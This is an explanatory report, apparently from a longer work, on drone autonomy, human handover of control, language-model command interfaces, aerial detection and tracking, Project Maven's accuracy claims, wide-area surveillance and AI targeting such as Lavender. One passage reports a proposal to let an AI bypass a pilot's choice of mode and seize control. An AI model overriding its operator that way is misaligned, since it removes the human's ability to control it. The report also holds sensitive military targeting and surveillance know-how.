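With adjustable autonomy, a task has several modes, and the operator or the software switches between them during the flight. *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008) gives the example of landing, where the operator can steer the aircraft down by hand, let it land itself with no way to intervene, or let it land itself while still being able to disconnect the autopilot. The paper also separates authority over the task from authority over the mode. This distinction matters because the operator's ability to disconnect the autopilot is of little use if the software can switch to the mode that removes it.

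Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, tested three modes of control in a flight simulator. Participants flew a Rafale, a crewed French fighter, on missions to strike several ground targets while avoiding missiles and no-fly zones. They flew with no help, with a simple autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI system that offered to take over height and heading. They could accept or refuse the AI system's offer.

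| | No help | Autopilot | AI offers to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Overall performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

Most of the improvement in strikes came with the ordinary autopilot. The three percentages could come from as few as 24 attempts per condition, with eight, three and two misses, so the AI's advantage over the autopilot may be a single strike. The sessions also appear to have run in a fixed order, with the AI condition last in each round, so practice may explain some of the gain. The study is better evidence that automation can relieve a busy pilot than that an AI should decide when to offer help.

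In this experiment, the pilot kept authority over the mode. Paul and colleagues write that a future version may let the AI bypass the pilot's choice and take control when time is short. The aircraft would then be most likely to change modes without permission when the pilot was busiest.

Some designs have no manual mode. Anduril chose not to give the Fury's operators a stick and throttle, its chief engineer explained in Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes collaborative combat aircraft from concept to combat readiness*. If a Fury misinterprets an order, the operator presumably has to send a better one instead of taking the controls. This design suits a busy fighter pilot, but it makes the quality of the orders more important.

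Control also has to pass between people, for instance when a fighter pilot runs low on fuel or a ground crew ends its shift. Each person may think the other is controlling the aircraft, or both may send it orders. Airline crews handle a similar problem with standard communication habits, and *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes building two of them into a software crew member. The software waits for an acknowledgement after passing on information, and one pilot in command listens to the rest of the crew but makes the final decision.

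In the example of the three areas, a fighter pilot who takes over from the ground operator needs to know that nobody is watching the farm, when the order expires and how much fuel each aircraft has left. The software can send this information with the offer of control and keep obeying the ground operator until the pilot acknowledges it. The acknowledgement does not prove that the pilot has understood the information, but it is still much better than a silent transfer because exactly one person is in command at every moment.

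### When the link fails

An aircraft that has lost its link cannot receive instructions, so someone has to decide beforehand what it will do. Typically it carries on for a short time in case the signal returns, perhaps climbing to regain it, and then flies a stored route home. The operator may instead have authorised it to finish the task alone within limits of time and area. An unarmed aircraft filming a bridge can do this fairly harmlessly and bring the recording home.

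Losing the link is a harder problem when the aircraft is armed. A human operator cannot control a CCA while the link is down, although the Air Force said in its statement on the July missile test that the operator keeps command and control "at all times". In the same statement, it promised that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously. That promise can still hold if an aircraft never fires while out of contact, but it is much weaker if permission the operator gave before the link failed still counts.

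An operator cannot immediately cancel an order when the aircraft is out of contact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal limits into machines, would have the aircraft's authority lapse at limits set in its mission plan, and a cancellation made during the loss of contact would take effect when the link returns. If the operator cancels at 14:10 with the link down and the plan expires at 14:30, the aircraft could spend up to 20 minutes carrying out a withdrawn order. An earlier expiry would shorten that period, but the aircraft would then abandon useful work whenever it lost radio contact for a while.

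An aircraft's silence also makes it harder to assign the others. If aircraft 2 stops transmitting over the bridge, the allocation software cannot distinguish a crash from a radio failure. If the software moves aircraft 1 from the farm to the bridge and aircraft 2 is still there, the bridge has two aircraft watching it and the farm has none. If the software waits and aircraft 2 has crashed, nobody watches the bridge. A time limit agreed before launch helps in both cases, because the silent aircraft leaves its area at a known time and the software can plan the other aircraft's assignments around that.

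A relay aircraft like the V-BAT in Oklahoma can make such failures rarer, but everything then depends on the relay. The Air Force has also hired Merlin Labs, which develops software to fly aircraft, to work on this part of A-GRA. According to Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*, Merlin's work covers how an aircraft detects faults, recovers from failures and adapts when its mission changes.

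### Orders in ordinary language

Drawing shapes and choosing from menus take attention that a pilot in a fight may not have. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might let the pilot simply say what the drones should do. Shi, Li and colleagues, in *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework*, designed such a system and tested it in simulated air combat.

A first step rewrites the pilot's sentence in a standard form. A language model on the drone compares the result with a library of behaviours that engineers loaded before the flight, and returns the number of the closest match. Separate software then flies that behaviour. While the behaviour runs, the language model checks whether the drone's situation meets the conditions for ending each step, and changes in icons and text keep the pilot informed. Before high-risk actions such as releasing a weapon,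 the drone waits for the pilot's authorisation. The simulation assumed a data link with no delays, lost messages or limits on capacity, so it did not test what happens when only part of an order arrives.

The model can only pick from the library, so it cannot invent a dangerous manoeuvre, but a wrong pick is still a valid order. If there are two bridges in the area and the software chooses the wrong one, task allocation finds the best aircraft for that bridge, the route planner finds a safe path to it, the autopilot flies that path accurately, and every layer reports success.

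An independent check on the model's output catches a different kind of mistake. In *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates the operator's request into a precise internal format, and a separate rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits before it goes ahead. Such limits can stop an aircraft from descending too low or entering forbidden airspace, but not from flying to the wrong bridge, because that breaks no rule. The paper's strongest results come from engineering simulations and the tracking of objects in orbit, and the teams of up to 200 aircraft that the system coordinated were also simulated.

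Many misreadings begin with an incomplete order. "Watch these three areas" leaves open whether one aircraft may cover two of them in turn. "Stay on the ridge until the convoy has passed" leaves open whether a truck ten minutes behind the others belongs to the convoy. A human wingman would probably know from the briefing, or ask. Designers can have a language model prompt the operator for clarification, but doing this for every order would soon make the interface slower than the menu it replaced.

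The usual safeguard is a read-back, in which the receiver repeats the order before acting on it. That does little good here, because "watching the bridge" could mean either bridge. A map showing the chosen bridge, the assigned aircraft and the finishing time would make the error easy to see, but the pilot would have to look at it, and speech was used to save the pilot's attention. Shi and colleagues require authorisation only for high-risk actions, which is a sensible compromise for weapons. Under that rule, however, an order to watch the wrong bridge would not need authorisation, and analysts could spend an hour studying the wrong trucks.

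## How software finds and follows people and vehicles in aerial video

An aircraft sends back perhaps 30 images a second, and software turns them into information an analyst can use, such as a dot on a map labeled "truck". First, a detector draws boxes around the parts of each image that seem to contain objects, and a classifier gives each box a label and a confidence score. A tracker then links the boxes in one image to those in the next, and another program works out where each object is on the ground. Each step uses only what the previous one produced, so a truck that the detector misses never gets a label, a track or a position.

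### How many pixels an object fills

For a camera pointing straight down, a simple formula gives the width of ground that one pixel covers:

ground size of a pixel = height × pixel pitch ÷ focal length

Pixel pitch is the width of one light-sensitive cell on the camera's chip. A lens with a longer focal length gives more zoom. If an aircraft flies at 5,000 metres with a pixel pitch of 5 micrometres and a focal length of 250 millimetres, each pixel covers a ground width of 5,000 × 0.000005 ÷ 0.25, or 0.1 metres. A car 4.5 metres long spans 45 pixels. A person seen from above is about half a metre across and spans about 5 pixels. A rifle and a shovel handle would each be about ten pixels long and half a pixel wide.

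A longer lens shows more detail but covers less ground. At 1,000 millimetres, each pixel covers 2.5 centimetres and the person spans 20 pixels, but a chip 4,000 pixels wide takes in 100 metres of ground instead of 400. Searching requires the wide view, so the software cannot search the rest of the road while the camera is zoomed in to check one truck. Flying lower involves the same trade-off and makes the aircraft easier to shoot down.

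Drone cameras also mostly point sideways, so the formula uses the distance to the object instead of the height. If the car is 5,000 metres to one side, it is about 7,100 metres from the camera, and each pixel covers at least 14 centimetres.

The problem is worse for satellites. Frank Whitworth, while director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses images for the US military, told The Cipher Brief that an object his agency needs to identify fills about 0.02 percent of the picture. A traveller's face at an automatic passport gate fills about 80 percent.

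When this first step fails, it usually loses detail that no later step can recover. Vibration blurs the image, cloud and shadow hide parts of it, and compressing the video to fit a narrow data link tends to smear the smallest objects.

### From pixels to labelled boxes

Most detectors are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the image. The first filters respond to edges and patches of colour. Later ones respond to combinations of these, such as a pale rectangle with a shadow along one side. To train the network, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of images, and a program adjusts the filters until the network's boxes match theirs.

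To reduce computation, the network merges neighbouring pixels, so the image gets coarser with each layer. A common design makes its finest predictions on a grid of cells 8 pixels wide. The 45-pixel car is five or six cells long, but the 5-pixel person is smaller than one cell. Designers of drone software often add a finer grid for this reason, as in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026). They can also cut the image into tiles and enlarge each one, which works well but may need more computing power than a small drone can carry.

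Detectors typically miss objects that are small or half hidden, merge two people standing close together, or draw a box around a rock.

The classifier, usually part of the same network, uses the pixels to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each of its categories and reports the category with the highest score. It typically fails by giving a wrong label a high score. A network trained on cars, trucks and tanks has no category for a combine harvester, so it will either label the harvester as one of those three or leave it out. A score of 0.9 means the label is right nine times out of ten only if someone has tested the network on similar images and confirmed that rate.

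*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) lists high detection rates, tolerable numbers of false alarms, and warnings about ambiguous or low-confidence results as parts of what makes such software reliable. These warnings are useful for a blurred truck but less useful for the harvester, because a network can give an unfamiliar object a high confidence score.

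### Missed objects and false alarms

Someone has to set the lowest score that produces an alert. This is the confidence threshold, and it decides what kind of mistakes the analyst will live with. Precision is the share of alerts that are right. Recall is the share of real objects that the software finds. Here are invented figures for an area that contains 100 military trucks:

| Threshold | Trucks found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
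|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 285 | 25% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5 | 91% | 50% |

At the lowest threshold, the software misses only five trucks, but the analyst has 380 alerts to check. At the highest, nearly every alert is a truck, but the software misses half the trucks. The right setting depends on the job. A team looking for a missing pilot would probably accept hundreds of false alarms, but a headquarters with two tired analysts might not.

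Precision also depends on how rare the objects are. If the same area contained 10 trucks instead of 100, the software at a threshold of 0.5 would find 8 of them and still raise 80 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 50 percent to 9 percent. Precision measured on an exercise ground full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to precision in a valley with only one tank.

A high accuracy figure can be misleading when what the software is looking for is rare. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a paper on software that screens online posts, points out that a program could label every post "not extreme" and still be 99.9 percent accurate if extremist posts are rare enough. Similarly, a detector that never reported a truck would miss every truck but still be right about almost every patch of desert.

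### Following an object and placing it on the map

The tracker uses an object's recent speed and direction to predict where the object will be in the next image. It then matches its predictions to the new boxes. This is the same kind of problem as assigning three aircraft to three areas, but with distances between boxes instead of flight times. Many trackers solve it with the same Hungarian algorithm.

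Matching is easy while the object stays in view. A car travelling at 15 metres a second moves half a metre between images, or 5 pixels with the camera in the example, much less than its own length. If the car drives under trees for four seconds, it travels 60 metres, or 600 pixels, and it may have turned. If two white cars then come out the other side, the tracker can easily give the first car's tracking number to the second, an error engineers call an identity switch. This is the typical failure of tracking, and it is particularly awkward because the screen may still show a single unbroken line, while whatever the analyst knew about the first car is now attached to the second.

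Video gives the software more than one chance to find an object, but the chances are not independent. If they were, a detector that finds a certain truck in 60 percent of images would miss it in ten images running only about once in 10,000 times. In practice, the truck is under the same tree in the same light in all ten images, and a rock that looks like a truck in one image will probably look like one in the next. Flying round to see the object from the other side is therefore a better check than watching it for another second.

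Software places the object on a map by combining the aircraft's position, the camera's direction and the height of the ground. From a height of 5,000 metres, an error of a tenth of a degree in the camera's direction shifts the calculated position by about 9 metres if the camera points straight down, and by about 17 metres if the object is 5,000 metres off to the side. In a town, 17 metres can be the distance to the next house, so the software can recognise and follow the right truck but report the wrong address.

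### Scores on public benchmarks

Armed forces rarely publish test results, but civilian researchers compare their detectors on shared sets of aerial images. The best known set, VisDrone, consists of drone pictures from 14 Chinese cities. Researchers usually train their detectors on 6,471 of the images and test them on 548 others, looking for ten categories of object such as pedestrian, car, bus and awning-tricycle.

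Most of the objects are small, which by convention means covering less area than a square of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels. The car in the earlier example counts as small, because at 45 by 18 pixels it covers 810. *LAF-YOLOv10* puts the share of small objects in VisDrone at 54 percent, *HDMamba-YOLO* (2026) at 60 percent of the training set and *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) at 68 percent. These figures probably cover different parts of the collection, because the total number of objects also differs, from about 343,000 in *LAF-YOLOv10* to 471,000 in *DroneScan-YOLO*. About 5 percent of the objects are smaller than 8 by 8 pixels, as the person seen from 5,000 metres would be.

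Detection software is usually scored by mean average precision. Researchers gradually lower the confidence threshold, record the precision at each level of recall, and average it within each category and then across all categories. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the hand-drawn box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The lenient version of the score requires 50 percent overlap, while the strict version averages the results for ten requirements from 50 to 95 percent.

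The same error in placing a box reduces the overlap more for small objects. If the box around a 5-by-5-pixel person is one pixel too far right and one too low, the overlap is 16 ÷ 34, or 47 percent, and the detection fails even the lenient test. The same error on the car gives an overlap of 86 percent, which meets eight of the ten requirements.

*A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (August 2026) still calls small objects a core challenge. It reports that LMF-UAV, a detector light enough to be practical on a drone, scores 24.6 percent on VisDrone by the strict measure. Much of the loss can come from boxes that are slightly off, so the score does not mean that three in four boxes are wrong. Larger networks would normally do better. Progress on light networks is steady but fairly slow. One redesign in the review gained 6.4 percent on the lenient measure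 while shrinking the network by up to 43 percent.

The AI-TOD benchmark covers even smaller objects, many of which consist of only a few pixels. Its training and validation images alone contain about 353,000 objects.

How much of this applies to military drones is debatable. VisDrone contains no tanks or people trying to hide, and cars far outnumber everything else. Researchers also compare many designs on the same 548 images, which tends to favour designs that happen to suit them. Armed forces have their own footage, infrared cameras and bigger computers. But the same geometry applies to them, and a military detector also has little information when a person fills 5 pixels.

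### Snow, jungle and damaged tanks

A detector learns from its training images. When the images it processes in use differ from those, which engineers call distribution shift, its error rate usually rises.

*A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) describes a drone that looks for people in snow. The drone's designers tested two networks on pictures with and without artificial snowflakes. The snowflakes cut a basic network's accuracy from 73 to 58 percent, but a more advanced network's only from 94 to 90 percent. Better networks can therefore be less sensitive to weather as well as more accurate. However, the drone found people from no higher than 27 metres, so the result may not hold at the height a Reaper flies.

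Haze has a similar effect, because it weakens the edges that a network's first filters respond to. New terrain changes the background, which can matter as much as the object. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's history of Project Maven, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The networks had presumably learned what a person looks like against dust, which the Afghan results alone could not have shown. In Ukraine the models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

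Camouflage is a shift that the enemy creates on purpose. Changes to an object's appearance can mislead a detector even when they would not fool a person, because the network may rely on patterns that people do not use. A detector can also mistake a fake object for a real one. When the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps first tried out AI targeting in an exercise in late 2020, the algorithm had to find an inflatable tank in an open field, and it did, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The inflatable was a practice target, but a decoy of the same shape would presumably have fooled the algorithm too.

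The standard remedy is to retrain the network on images from the new place. In the first weeks of the full-scale war in Ukraine, American staff collected more satellite pictures and got companies to retrain the algorithms overnight on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a similar but smaller case, in which soldiers saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

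Retraining takes labelled images, perhaps 10,000 for a single algorithm according to the review of Manson's book. The NGA has planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling. Someone also has to notice that the software needs retraining. A fall in recall is harder to notice than a rise in false alarms, because a missed truck produces no alert and analysts who rely on the alerts may have no other way to know it was there. The software is likely to perform worst at the start of a war in a new place, before anyone has the images to retrain it.

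### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Project Maven has faced most of these problems. The project was Colonel Cukor's idea. To show the Pentagon's leaders that software could search drone video, a colleague of his paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that the demonstration was enough to impress Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

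A team of 12 met the deadline, and in December 2017 its algorithms began marking people, cars and types of building in video from the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes how the software drew boxes around objects, classified them and tracked them, while a Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur put them on a map. Analysts had previously done all this by hand. The algorithms ran on the computers that received the video, not on the drone.

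Accounts of this first deployment differ. Government Executive placed it somewhere in the Middle East and reported that the team had trained the algorithms on video from another part of the region. General Shanahan, Maven's director, said the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals, and the team updated the algorithm six times in about eight days. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven arrived in Iraq, Syria and Somalia that month, with models first trained on footage from Somalia. Both accounts could be true if they describe different sites.

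According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Their opinion of it later improved somewhat, with help from a contractor. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

By the end of 2018 Maven was in use at more than 60 sites, but Google, its most famous supplier, had decided not to renew its contract after employees learned of the work and protested. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped that promise less than seven years later. The protest had less effect on Maven than its fame suggests. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ran out in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

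Early users had to view the detections in whatever video software they already had, so Cukor had been looking for a single screen to show them on. He had hoped Google would build a kind of Google Earth for war. Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan, supplied the prototype that became the Maven Smart System.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes Maven, the Pentagon programme that includes the recognition algorithms, from the Maven Smart System, the software platform that displays their results along with much other data. By 2024, US Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 data sources. When a vision model finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Blue boxes mark places that forces may not strike (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024, *AI in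 Military Decision Support Systems*). The user can check the label, compare the aircraft and weapons nearby, and order a strike from the same screen.

The 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform in exercises from 2020 and put it to serious use in 2022, when it began passing what it called "points of interest" to Ukraine. It passed on 267 on its busiest day. Probasco reports that in later exercises about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. These output figures show that the platform saves a great deal of labour, but they don't measure how often the yellow boxes are right.

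NATO acquired its own version in 2025. The platform had more than 20,000 users in May of that year, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 by 2026, relying on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the platform become a permanent programme with its own budget line. It now also includes large language models, until now Anthropic's Claude, which can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. According to GZERO Media (2026), the language models raised the number of targets the system could process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000. They rely on the older vision models to find objects in the video, so their usefulness depends on whether those models found the right ones. Detections from the vision models have figured in strikes since at least 2019.

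### Where the 60 percent figure comes from

Articles about Maven often say it is about 60 percent accurate, but there are two figures of about 60 percent, more than six years apart.

Government Executive reported that in the ScanEagle trial of December 2017, the computer identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and around 80 percent just over a week after the start. There was no comparison with human analysts. The 80 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Manson's finding that more than half of the early detections were wrong, though the two may describe different sites or measures. If the trial counted how often the software correctly named objects that were really there, the software could score 80 percent and still produce many false detections, such as boxes around rocks.

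The later figure is the one people usually quote alongside human performance. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reports that, using various types of imagery, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven closer to 60 percent, falling to 30 percent in snow. The original source appears to be Manson's February 2024 reporting for Bloomberg on the 18th Airborne Corps. This figure covers tanks, which nobody had reported on in 2017, and several kinds of imagery instead of video from one small drone.

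Published accounts of the comparison between soldiers and software leave out most of what a reader needs to interpret it: the number of images, how long the soldiers had to look at each, and how many false alarms either side raised. The human figure needs as much care as the software's. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, warns that "human accuracy" is often just the result of an improvised test on some group of people. Even for handwritten digits, three experiments in 1991 gave three different results for human readers.

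If the figures are roughly right and measure recall, Maven could still be very useful. Analysts who can watch only a tenth of the video will find at most about 8 tanks in every 100, while software that searches all of it will mark 60. Combining the two could do better than either. If soldiers and software missed tanks independently, they would both miss only about 6 in 100, though in practice tanks that are hard for one to find are often hard for the other. False alarms could outweigh these benefits, and neither figure measures them.

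Later claims are more favourable and less specific. In May 2024, a few months after the Bloomberg reporting, Whitworth said that the NGA's Maven models meet or exceed human performance in detection, classification and tracking. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* repeats the wording but gives no figures, test conditions or types of object. The models may well have improved a lot, since they had more data and better networks every year. They may also beat people at some tasks, such as counting parked aircraft in clear weather, and not at others. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the models had improved by 80 percent in one year, but he was referring to the time they take to produce a detection.

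Recognition on board the aircraft seems to be further behind, at least in the American programmes that Manson has written about. In March 2026 she told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful on drones meant to find and attack targets by themselves. These drones have a harder task than terminal guidance in Ukraine, where a person has usually picked out the target and the software only has to track it. Engineers had adapted Maven's algorithms to run on the drones and trained them on large amounts of data about Chinese warships. In a demonstration in the summer of 2025, the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. A 150-metre ship would span 1,500 pixels with the camera in the earlier example, so the target's size in the image was probably not the main obstacle. Manson blamed late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software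 to many different drones.

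## How tracking becomes a judgement about a person

A tracker produces a line on a map with times attached. One line might show that a man left a house at ten past seven, walked to a farm and came back at dusk. After three weeks of these lines, an analyst knows that he makes the walk every day except Friday and that a white car stops at the house on Tuesdays. This record of where a person or vehicle goes, and when, is called a pattern of life.

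Armed forces use patterns of life to work out who lives in a house, who visits it and when it is empty, and also to judge whether someone is a fighter. That judgement needs much more than a good tracker, because video can show a person walking to a farm but not whether they belong to an armed group.

### Cameras that film a whole town

An ordinary drone camera can follow one car. If two passengers get out and walk off in different directions, the operator has to pick one and will probably lose the other. A wide-area camera films both, along with everyone else in the town, and stores the images so that an analyst can trace the second passenger later.

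The best-known system is Gorgon Stare, which Reapers carry in a pod. Its first version covered a square of 4 by 4 kilometres and its second covers 10 by 10, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. FlightGlobal reports that one Reaper with the second version can monitor everything that moves in that area for several hours. The second version builds on a camera system called ARGUS-IS. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed it to photograph more than 40 square kilometres at least 12 times a second. Each pixel covers 15 centimetres of ground.

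At that resolution, one square kilometre takes more than 44 million pixels, according to *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas*. Forty square kilometres take about 1.8 billion, and the camera produces over 21 billion a second. A person still spans only about three pixels. If Gorgon Stare spreads the same number of pixels over 100 square kilometres, each pixel covers about 24 centimetres and a person spans about two. That may be enough to follow someone walking across a field, but not to recognise them.

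Israeli drones carry a similar system. *Comment les drones israéliens génèrent des cibles au-dessus de Gaza* (Benjakob, 2026) describes internal army documents that the newspaper Haaretz obtained. Ten cameras on one Hermes drone film 80 square kilometres, nearly a quarter of the Gaza Strip. Analysts can run the recording backwards to trace an object to where it came from. The documents describe the system as a particularly effective generator of targets and intelligence. Onboard software called Server in the Sky detects and classifies objects, decides whether to track or report them, and hands over surveillance of an area to another drone when cloud blocks the view.

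Police have tried the technology too. In 2020 Baltimore hired a company to photograph the city from crewed planes once a second. Each photograph covered 83 square kilometres and showed each person as a single pixel.

### Giving a track a name

A person who appears as a single pixel in aerial images can still be identified by their habits. Most people start and end the day at home, so a track that stops at the same address every night probably belongs to someone who lives there. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit cited *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), a study of phone location data by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues. They analysed 15 months of data from about 1.5 million people and found that four randomly chosen points were enough to single out 95 percent of them.

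Someone still has to match the track to a record with a name on it. Baltimore's contractor could link its images to the police's street cameras, gunshot detectors and licence plate readers. If the planes lost a car at sunset, a plate reader might find it again the next morning.

Military analysts also use phones. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, has described Blue Devil, a system for Afghanistan that paired a wide-area camera with listening devices. Software can also link video to other intelligence automatically. Sierra Nevada Corporation, the manufacturer, says in its *Gorgon Stare Benefits & Features* that a message from another intelligence source can open a live video window over the location it reports, without anyone steering the camera there.

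Phone masts give only a rough position, so matching a phone to a track takes several records. Suppose a mast places a phone in one district at eight o'clock, when 1,000 tracks pass through the district. If each later record rules out nine in ten of the remaining tracks, three more records leave a single track. But a husband and wife who share a car would fit all four records equally well, and the phone might have belonged to their son last week. Human Rights Watch (2024) calls a phone an unreliable stand-in for a person, especially in a war, when people often change numbers and devices.

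Identity switches, in which the tracker jumps to the wrong car, also become more likely as a track gets longer. A tracker that stays with the right car at 99 of every 100 busy junctions has only about a 60 percent chance of still following it after 50 junctions.

### What a visit proves

Suppose analysts are tracking the right man, and he visits an enemy commander's house three evenings a week. He may be a fighter, but he may also be the commander's cousin, his doctor or his children's mathematics tutor. A sharper camera would not settle the question, because their visits would look the same. To infer that he belongs to the commander's group, the analyst has to assume that fighters visit such houses and that few other people do. The second assumption is weaker, and testing it requires knowledge of the neighbourhood.

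Erricka Bridgeford, one of the people who sued over the Baltimore flights, leads a group called Ceasefire Baltimore and goes to the scenes of shootings as soon as she can. On a map of tracks, she would appear as someone who repeatedly arrives where a person has just been shot.

Adding other records can help less than it seems to, because several of them may reflect the same fact. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, an organisation that documents civilian harm, is a fictional story built around technology that armed forces already use. In it, software rates a man called Christo at seven out of ten, the cut-off score, for likely membership of the enemy army. About 30 percent of his Facebook connections belong to that army, he has made six recent calls to its members, and he has travelled near one of its bases three times. If Christo has a brother in the army, that would innocently explain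 all three patterns.

A surveillance drone films four people loading crates into trucks, and software labels them "military-aged males" based on their size and gait. An analyst who already suspects a weapons delivery might become more confident after seeing the label, even though it would fit four men moving furniture equally well.

### When fighters are rare

Precision falls when fighters are rare, just as it does with trucks. Imagine a town of 100,000 people, 100 of them fighters, and software that is right 99 percent of the time about fighters and about everyone else:

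| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 people flagged, or 9 percent, are fighters, even though the software classifies 99 percent of the town correctly. For nine in ten flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only 11 of the 99,900 people who are not fighters, or about one in 9,000. No published test of software that judges people from their movements shows an error rate anywhere near that low.

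The result changes if analysts start from an event instead of a whole population. If they trace 200 people back from a rocket launch site and half are fighters, the same software would flag 99 fighters and one other person. This is the best argument for rewinding video from an attack, but it does not apply to searching an entire town for people who look suspicious.

### American strikes on unnamed people

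During its drone campaign in Pakistan, the CIA attacked groups of men without knowing their names, because their behaviour resembled that of militants. Officials called these "signature strikes", as opposed to "personality strikes" on known individuals. Drone video supplied much of the evidence about behaviour, such as armed men travelling in a convoy, and drones then fired the missiles. Many men in the region carried rifles, so some of this behaviour was a poor guide to who was a militant.

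The same problem of judging membership arose in Somalia. For most of President Obama's time in office, American forces could target suspected members of the armed group Al Shabab only if they posed a threat to the United States. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, a directive that President Trump signed in 2017 let them kill a person solely because they judged that person to be a member. The Pentagon reported 14 strikes in 2016, 35 in 2017 and 45 in 2018.

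The magazine asked US Africa Command, the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Council how they determined whether the people they killed belonged to Al Shabab, but none of them answered. One former Somali security adviser said the Americans had too few linguists and too little intelligence from the ground to justify the strikes. If that is right, they also lacked the people who could best explain why a man was standing in a particular field.

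Some of these strikes may have targeted people the Americans could name. Africa Command would not discuss its surveillance methods either, so outsiders cannot tell how much its judgement depended on drone video.

### Lavender

Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army relied almost completely on it in the first weeks of the war.

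In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation on a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool that shared its technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers give the software data on a few people they believe are militants and on many more whose status they do not know. The software finds features that distinguish the first group, then scores everyone else by how closely they match.

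The method can work when the known cases are typical of the unknown ones. Militants already known to an intelligence service are probably not typical, because it found them through particular phones, friends or places. Some of the known cases may also be mislabelled. According to Fortune (2024), the data used to train Lavender included some civil defence workers. If so, the software may have learned to treat their habits as signs that a person is a militant.

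Nobody has published the full list of features Lavender uses. A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, describes a very similar "target machine" and gives examples, including membership of a chat group with a suspected militant and repeated changes of phone or address. Frequent changes of address might help identify militants in peacetime, but on 13 October 2023 the army ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. If Lavender used that feature, the order gave many civilians one of the characteristics used to identify suspects.

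The officers said the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases. Ynetnews reports that the intelligence unit checked a random sample and found 90 percent accuracy, and the army then approved extensive use. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of them.

That would be a surprisingly good result. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so the software would have wrongly marked only about one civilian in 600, or one in 300 excluding children. The true error rate may have been higher, because the checkers presumably compared the software's results with the army's own intelligence, some of which the software had already used. It is also unclear whether they counted people only loosely connected to a militant group as errors.

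The rate would also change with the cut-off score. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, describe a scale from 1 to 100 with a movable cut-off. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, says the army lowered the cut-off on days when it had hit its initial targets and still had aircraft available. Each reduction would have added people whose classification was less certain, so a sample from an earlier day could not show how accurate the software was for them.

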